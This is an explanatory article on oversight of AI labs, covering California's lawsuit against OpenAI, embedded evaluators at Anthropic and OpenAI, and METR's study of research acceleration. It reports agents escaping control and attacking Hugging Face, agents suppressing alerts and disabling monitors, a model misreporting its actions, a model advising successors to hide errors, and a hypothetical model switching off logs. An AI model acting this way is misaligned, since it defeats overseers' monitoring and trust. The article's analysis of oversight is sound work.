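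ITPro has named the testing company Irregular as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. When an outside contractor tests a laboratory's model, each company may assume that the other is watching, and an alert in one company's systems may not reach the people at the other who could stop the model.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what he called a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. It also calls OpenAI's unsafe testing a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a large number of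 people.

OpenAI's technical report supports part of the first accusation, stating that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The complaint is less reliable on how OpenAI found out about its loss of control. It says OpenAI claims to have learned of this from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's report describes its own alert on 19 July, followed by an exchange with Hugging Face that confirmed the link. Both accounts reflect poorly on OpenAI, because Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before that alert.

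According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. Bonta says he cannot tell, because OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The total alone does not show whether a case was harmless or as serious as the Medicare breach.

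Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents can do that, reviewers who receive no alerts can't conclude that nothing happened. Somebody has to check independently that the monitor is still running, for example by sending it a planted case and seeing whether it raises an alert.

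He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total $400,000, very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

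OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be picking on one company for a problem that all the big labs had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently on the problem since July. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI's steps include new safeguards and independent reports.

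He is right that other laboratories' agents have broken into real systems, and that may be a reason to investigate those laboratories too. But it does not answer the complaint that OpenAI's staff had warnings in May and June and kept the tests running. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the filing.

### Reports by the model itself

Anthropic also asks Claude to tell the people it works for about any rogue behaviour it knows of, whether its own or another AI's, even if nobody has asked. This request appears in Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that describes how Claude should think and behave. Some of the Claude models that Anthropic uses internally have a direct way to escalate concerns.

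A model may detect things that a monitor would miss. For example, an agent that takes over another agent's half-finished task can detect that the first agent used a password it should not have had. The second agent can also explain why this looks wrong, which could save a reviewer most of the ten minutes in the earlier example.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a clear report from one of them might have been enough to stop it. Suppose each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the attack to a person. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be

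$$1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 0.999$$

But the agents would not decide independently, because most of them ran on the same model and they were exchanging messages. If one copy treated the attack as a legitimate way to finish its task, the others probably would too, and the chance of a report could be much closer to 1 per cent than to 99.9 per cent. A report from a separately trained model would be more useful than one from another copy.

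A model's reports about its own conduct are the hardest to rely on. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and a model with that fault would be unreliable at reporting its own misconduct. Training could make this worse. If a laboratory penalises a model each time it admits to breaking a rule, the model may learn to keep breaking the rule without admitting it.

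Models can also report too much. If Claude wrongly raised a concern in one session out of 10,000, a million sessions a day would produce 100 false alerts, which would take about two more shifts to review.

Claude is supposed to report concerns to people within its chain of command. In the January version of the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out, at least for now, reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough. This is sensible while models still make confident mistakes. A user could show Claude forged evidence of a crime, and a model that acted alone could send the police to an innocent person's home. If many copies made the same mistake, this could happen perhaps thousands of times.

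The restriction also means that a report about Anthropic itself goes to Anthropic. An employee with the same worry can take it to a board member if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, and can resign and speak publicly if nobody listens. Claude can object or refuse to continue, but whether anyone outside Anthropic hears about the worry depends on the people who read the report.

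## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic embedded six evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and gave them office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. An ordinary outside reviewer reads what the company sends and may never learn what it left out, but an embedded evaluator can look for the missing information or ask employees about it.

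METR was also finishing a separate study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. It published the results on 5 November, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Three years of looking in from outside

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, when it was still part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Tests like these measure what a model can do but reveal little about how a company uses the model internally or how well the company monitors it. In October 2025, METR also began to review Anthropic's own arguments about risk.

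In the first of these reviews, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. But METR acknowledged that its methods would not have been reliable if the developer had tried to manipulate the review.

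For the next review, in March 2026, METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6, and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR's *Updates* also lists a more practical exercise, published the same month, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

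In May, METR was much less satisfied with Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of it, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research alone.

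In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment of the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start to operate outside the companies' control. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, and Anthropic pledged to bring them in.

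The difficult part was deciding what the evaluators could publish. In the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside reviewers' publications because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, cited a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another explained that the information a company most wants to keep secret can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

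### The terms of 15 October

The six evaluators have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks (the risks that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend).

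Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the models' internal design) remain off limits. Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other AI companies. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The worry has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

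This exclusion could still matter because developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and an evaluator may need to know something about the architecture to judge how much of the model's thinking appears there. The evaluator would then have to persuade Anthropic that the question was important enough for an exception.

METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted material. The six evaluators must keep their work from the rest of METR, including colleagues on other projects with Anthropic.

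Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third (METR) | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

The terms reported in October do not let METR stop a training run or delay a release. METR's influence depends on persuading Anthropic's managers or publishing something that leads others to pressure them.

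### How quickly Anthropic was improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models had begun to grow faster, and how much of any change was due to AI. If AI helps build better AI, the time between new models may shrink, leaving people less time to find each model's faults. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

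The embedded evaluators did not conduct this study. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote that it had begun well before the embedding arrangement and was separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

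Most of the METR staff who worked on the study concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The estimate applies to tasks where it is clear what counts as success. It is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement behind the estimate came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

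That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how the researchers analyse the data. Other reasonable analyses gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make recent growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

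METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic increasing its training compute (the computing power it uses to train models) faster than before. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. On the central estimate, Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra year, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years of progress without it.

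Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. Those who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on similar evidence, so there is good reason to doubt the exact number.

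But even if the employees were right, the whole company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. A project might take 20 weeks, with 11 for staff to do their work and nine for computers to finish training runs. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast, their 11 weeks shrink to less than one, and the project takes about ten weeks, half as long as before. However fast the staff worked, the project would still take at least nine weeks.

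In this example, the training runs are a bottleneck that would prevent much further acceleration. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic and thought the pace could increase further by default. It also saw signs that AI would soon contribute more without human help, although McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

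In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) argues that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear, and points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several of them. His forecast therefore depends heavily on a part of the study that outsiders cannot check.

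### Models and reports the public had not seen

METR could study several models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of the recent ones, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. As Mowshowitz explains, someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

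Access to private documents was just as useful. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also considered it plausible that the overall factor was more than two.

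The public statement was defensible because Anthropic's best guess was below two, but it omitted how close to two the estimate was and how unsure the company was about it. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story.

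The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but a factor of two matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Doubling the pace of progress with AI's help is one of the policy's two tests for a "highly capable" model. A steady pace does not count, but METR's data suggest the pace has not been steady.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main study, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, went further. Based on her reading of the study and the policy, she said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

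Anthropic's policy relies partly on employees to object if a public report hides something important, but since July fewer of them have been entitled to read the complete version. Employees who lost that access could no longer check the public version against the complete one, as METR did.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. If so, its result is more convincing than one that confirmed what the team already believed. The result also went against what Anthropic had told the public in August, so METR is unlikely to have simply adopted the company's view.

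### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November study. That right was broader than the one it announced for the embedded evaluators, which covers only narrow categories of information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

METR used that right in its opening paragraph. It said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

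Readers might not have agreed with METR even if they had seen everything. METR explains that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. This ambiguity is a reason to be cautious about the conclusions, and it also makes the redactions a more serious problem. An independent reading would have been especially useful here, whereas with clear evidence another expert would probably have reached the same conclusion as METR.

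According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help competitors speed up. McCandlish accepted that withholding them made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others "a road map" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

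The safety argument is serious. If Anthropic had found a method that made its research much faster, publishing it could help a company with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic would also want to hide the method if it cared only about profit, so readers cannot tell from the redactions which reason mattered more. When the study came out, the company was planning to go public later that month, which gave it another commercial reason to protect its trade secrets.

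A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing the evidence. The two could work separately and publish only whether they agreed. The public would still have to trust both, but this would protect against an honest mistake by one team. In October, METR was the only evaluator Anthropic had named in its top tier.

It is unclear whether the narrower rules for embedded evaluators would have made the November study much more open. Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and a study of why research has become faster can hardly avoid them. Under those rules, METR could at least have challenged individual redactions in public. The earlier report on four companies had few important redactions, but it was about whether agents might escape control, which a company can discuss without revealing how it trains its models.

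### Six people

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that this access comes with an employee-level volume of material, such as training records, incident reports and test results, and that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with it. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in banks, but Krell notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

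Some rough arithmetic supports him. Six people have about 240 working hours a week between them. If Anthropic produced 480 relevant documents a week and each took half an hour to read, reading them all would take up the team's whole week. If three of the documents described a serious problem and the team read a random quarter of the 480, it would miss all three about 42 per cent of the time.

However, evaluators choose documents deliberately. They can follow a suspicion or ask employees where to look, and one well-placed employee may save them weeks of reading. In METR's three-week exercise in March, one person found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. Krell would probably accept this, because he argues that small teams find real problems in the areas they reach and say little about the rest.

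The November study gives a better idea of what six people could cover. Investigating the pace of progress took about 28 weeks of one person's time, plus whatever time Anthropic's staff spent helping. At that rate, six people could do about ten such studies a year. Answering ten well-chosen questions would greatly improve on what outsiders knew before, but a laboratory that trains several models a year, runs many internal agents and keeps changing its safeguards would raise far more than ten.

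Krell calls the arrangement a pilot and wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, said companies rarely give an independent party this kind of access voluntarily. He hoped other developers would do the same.

### SecureBio, Accenture and METR's money

Anthropic has set out four requirements for embedded evaluators, according to Clubic. They need expertise, which includes understanding how a test can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They must be independent, which means they own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. They need access that extends to training and safeguards, and they must be free to publish. Of the three organisations Anthropic named in October, METR comes closest to meeting all four requirements.

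SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Requiring approval is easier to justify in biology than in most fields, because an evaluator could accidentally publish something that helps a person make a weapon. But narrow redactions could deal with that danger, and an approval requirement also lets the company withhold findings that are embarrassing but not dangerous. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

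Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, is due to evaluate Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave and assess whether they act as intended. Accenture and Anthropic have also agreed to commit at least $1 billion each to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. If Faculty found that a safeguard was useless, it would be criticising a joint investment by its parent company and its customer, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's second requirement. Faculty's staff may still be excellent testers, and Accenture's investment gives it some reason to want the safeguards to work. Tom's Hardware reports that some critics of private auditors see a parallel with conflicts of interest in accounting and think only government regulation would be adequate.

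METR avoids this problem by accepting no payment for its assessments. Individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute fund it instead. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it is unlikely to need Anthropic's money soon. AI companies do give it free access to their models, which has some financial value. In the November study, METR used Anthropic's free tokens, the units in which companies meter language model use, mostly to analyse data. METR says it discloses any conflict of interest that it cannot mitigate.

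But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to work there, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement. An evaluator that doesn't want money may still want access, because its research, reputation and appeal to donors depend on it. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, which experts have raised as a concern, according to NDTV. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, by contrast, researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.

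Some evidence suggests that this has not silenced METR. It said publicly in May that one of Anthropic's reports did not support its own conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. If Anthropic had wanted only praise, it would probably have chosen someone else. A finding that threatened an important release or the share price would be a harder test, but by early November METR had published nothing that clearly did so.

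## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said they would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The first four agreements, which OpenAI announced in November, allow much less. One requires evaluators to involve the company before discussing anything substantive with an employee it has not approved.

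### The summer pilot

OpenAI had tried a small version of the idea before Altman's promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehaviour. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. On site, they had OpenAI employees with them and used company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

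The assessors found several new weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, reports that the evaluators said they had not intended the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. The pilot seems to have worked well as a security test, because OpenAI learned of flaws it could fix. The public learned only that the flaws had existed in July and that OpenAI says it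 has dealt with them.

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher also investigated the attack on Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If all three worked eight hours each day, they had a combined 144 hours on site. They acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

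### Four assessors

OpenAI announced the new agreements on 16 November. It promised the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff |
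| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment in post-training, a later stage of training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

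In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within the selected run and the agreed access. If it finds nothing alarming there, that will be weak evidence about other runs. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on another test of the monitoring system.

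Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer, though it will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal shows some independence, but a firm that helps OpenAI debug its training, however usefully, is closer to a supplier than to an independent monitor.

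### What Apollo will test

Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly pursue their own aims, has published more detailed terms. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as attempts by models to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. OpenAI has already seen similar behavior during training, when GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

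Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

All four are claims that OpenAI would like to be true, so Apollo's job is largely to look for evidence against them. To test the claim about training, Apollo can examine the rewards. If the grading software gives full marks to an agent that has hidden a mistake, the agent may learn to hide mistakes. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

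The claim about detectable reasoning affects how far the other claims can be relied on. Suppose a model attempts subversion in ten sessions. If its reasoning reveals the attempt nine times in ten, a search of all the sessions will almost certainly find at least one attempt. If its reasoning reveals the attempt one time in 20, the search has about a 60 per cent chance of finding none.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and a second on the other three claims. Each report must cover its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

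### What Apollo can see and publish

For agreed claims, models and periods, Apollo can examine relevant code and data, query checkpoints and study the results of training runs, including rewards and any available records of the models' reasoning. According to UA.News, which relays a TechCrunch story, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable.

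OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule makes some sense, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and an attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm testimony against itself.

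OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls this right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency".

### An engineer with a story

Suppose OpenAI's staff used one of the agreed models in 200,000 sessions during the agreed period, and in 20 of them the model switched off a log and then did something it had no permission to do. OpenAI's monitors missed all 20. The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is therefore false, but Apollo does not know this. If Apollo reads 5,000 sessions chosen at random, it has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of the 20.

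An engineer who is not on the approved list tells an evaluator at lunch that she has noticed the behaviour. The evaluator has to stop the conversation and involve OpenAI. OpenAI lets it continue, and the engineer explains how the model switched off the log. She adds that a manager heard about this in August and let people keep using the model.

Apollo now knows what to look for, so it searches the records and finds all 20 sessions. It can publish that finding without an attestation. But it finds nothing in writing about the manager, and OpenAI declines to attest to that part of the story.

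OpenAI then asks for redactions. It cannot object to the finding for being embarrassing, but it argues that the number of sessions, the model's name and the way the model switched off the log are confidential, and these details come out of the report.

Readers would learn that Apollo had found at least one attempt at subversion, that it had seen evidence it could not publish, and that OpenAI had declined to confirm something an employee had said. They would not learn whether there were 20 sessions or 2,000, and they would probably not learn about the manager. This is still much more than they would get from a company that published nothing, and a regulator or journalist would know which questions to ask next.

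The result is much worse if the engineer stays quiet after hearing that OpenAI must join the conversation. Apollo then reads its 5,000 sessions, most likely finds no subversion, and reports that. A clean random sample of that size is compatible with a subversion rate of up to about 0.06 per cent, or 120 of the 200,000 sessions. Apollo could explain this, but many readers would remember only that it had found nothing.

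The rule on unapproved employees may matter more than the rules on redaction, because Apollo can object to a redacted paragraph but can't report what it would have learned from a conversation the rule prevented.

### Three dismissals

An OpenAI engineer in that position would have a recent reason to stay quiet. On 8 October, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the company's safety bodies. Two of them linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators.

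Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job," as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any.

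Wang did not mention a particular conversation, but warned that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next".

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* has the full statement. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it generally kept employment matters private. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, though OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

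Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to act if the researchers had passed on secrets without permission, since Altman's plan depends on staff being able to share some things with evaluators and not others. But the company gave no further details of what they had done, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Without those details, other employees cannot easily tell which conversations are safe. The researchers warned in their letter that this was already making former colleagues less willing to speak freely.

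An approved list could help here, because an employee on Apollo's list at least knows that the company has agreed to the conversation. Employees not on the list, including anyone whose work OpenAI would rather not discuss, have less protection.

Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and it announced the new agreement less than six weeks later.

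### How employee-like the access is

Korbak was still not satisfied. He wrote that embedded auditors need the same access as employees, and that hiring them for "a specific job" would defeat the purpose. In his view, Altman's promise was "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these interviews are important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, different people at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem, and an evaluator who could search their messages might have connected the parts.

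OpenAI has reasons for caution. The same organisations may evaluate its competitors, as METR does at Anthropic, and a company's Slack contains much that is unrelated to safety. But OpenAI could have addressed at least some of these concerns in other ways, such as by adopting a rule like Anthropic's that embedded evaluators keep their work from the rest of METR.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking the company's safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learned. The company also argued that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and said assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the list.

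The industry had no agreed standard, but METR had suggested in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, and Anthropic had announced its terms a month before OpenAI did. Altman had also made his promise without waiting for a standard.

ITPro reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge, though he praises its choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to something better.

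Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, argued that evaluators need "employee-equivalent access". It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted narrower terms and described them as an ambitious first step. That was probably reasonable, because Apollo would see far more than before and could tell the public what it had not seen. But OpenAI could get credit for having embedded evaluators regardless of what they can examine.

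### One part of one model's training

By early December, Apollo was using its right to complain. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already judged the terms too weak for a credible embedded evaluation. Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

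OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Roon, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, replied that the part in question was the complete training run of a frontier model called GPT-Next, according to Elbadil's Arabic article *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026).

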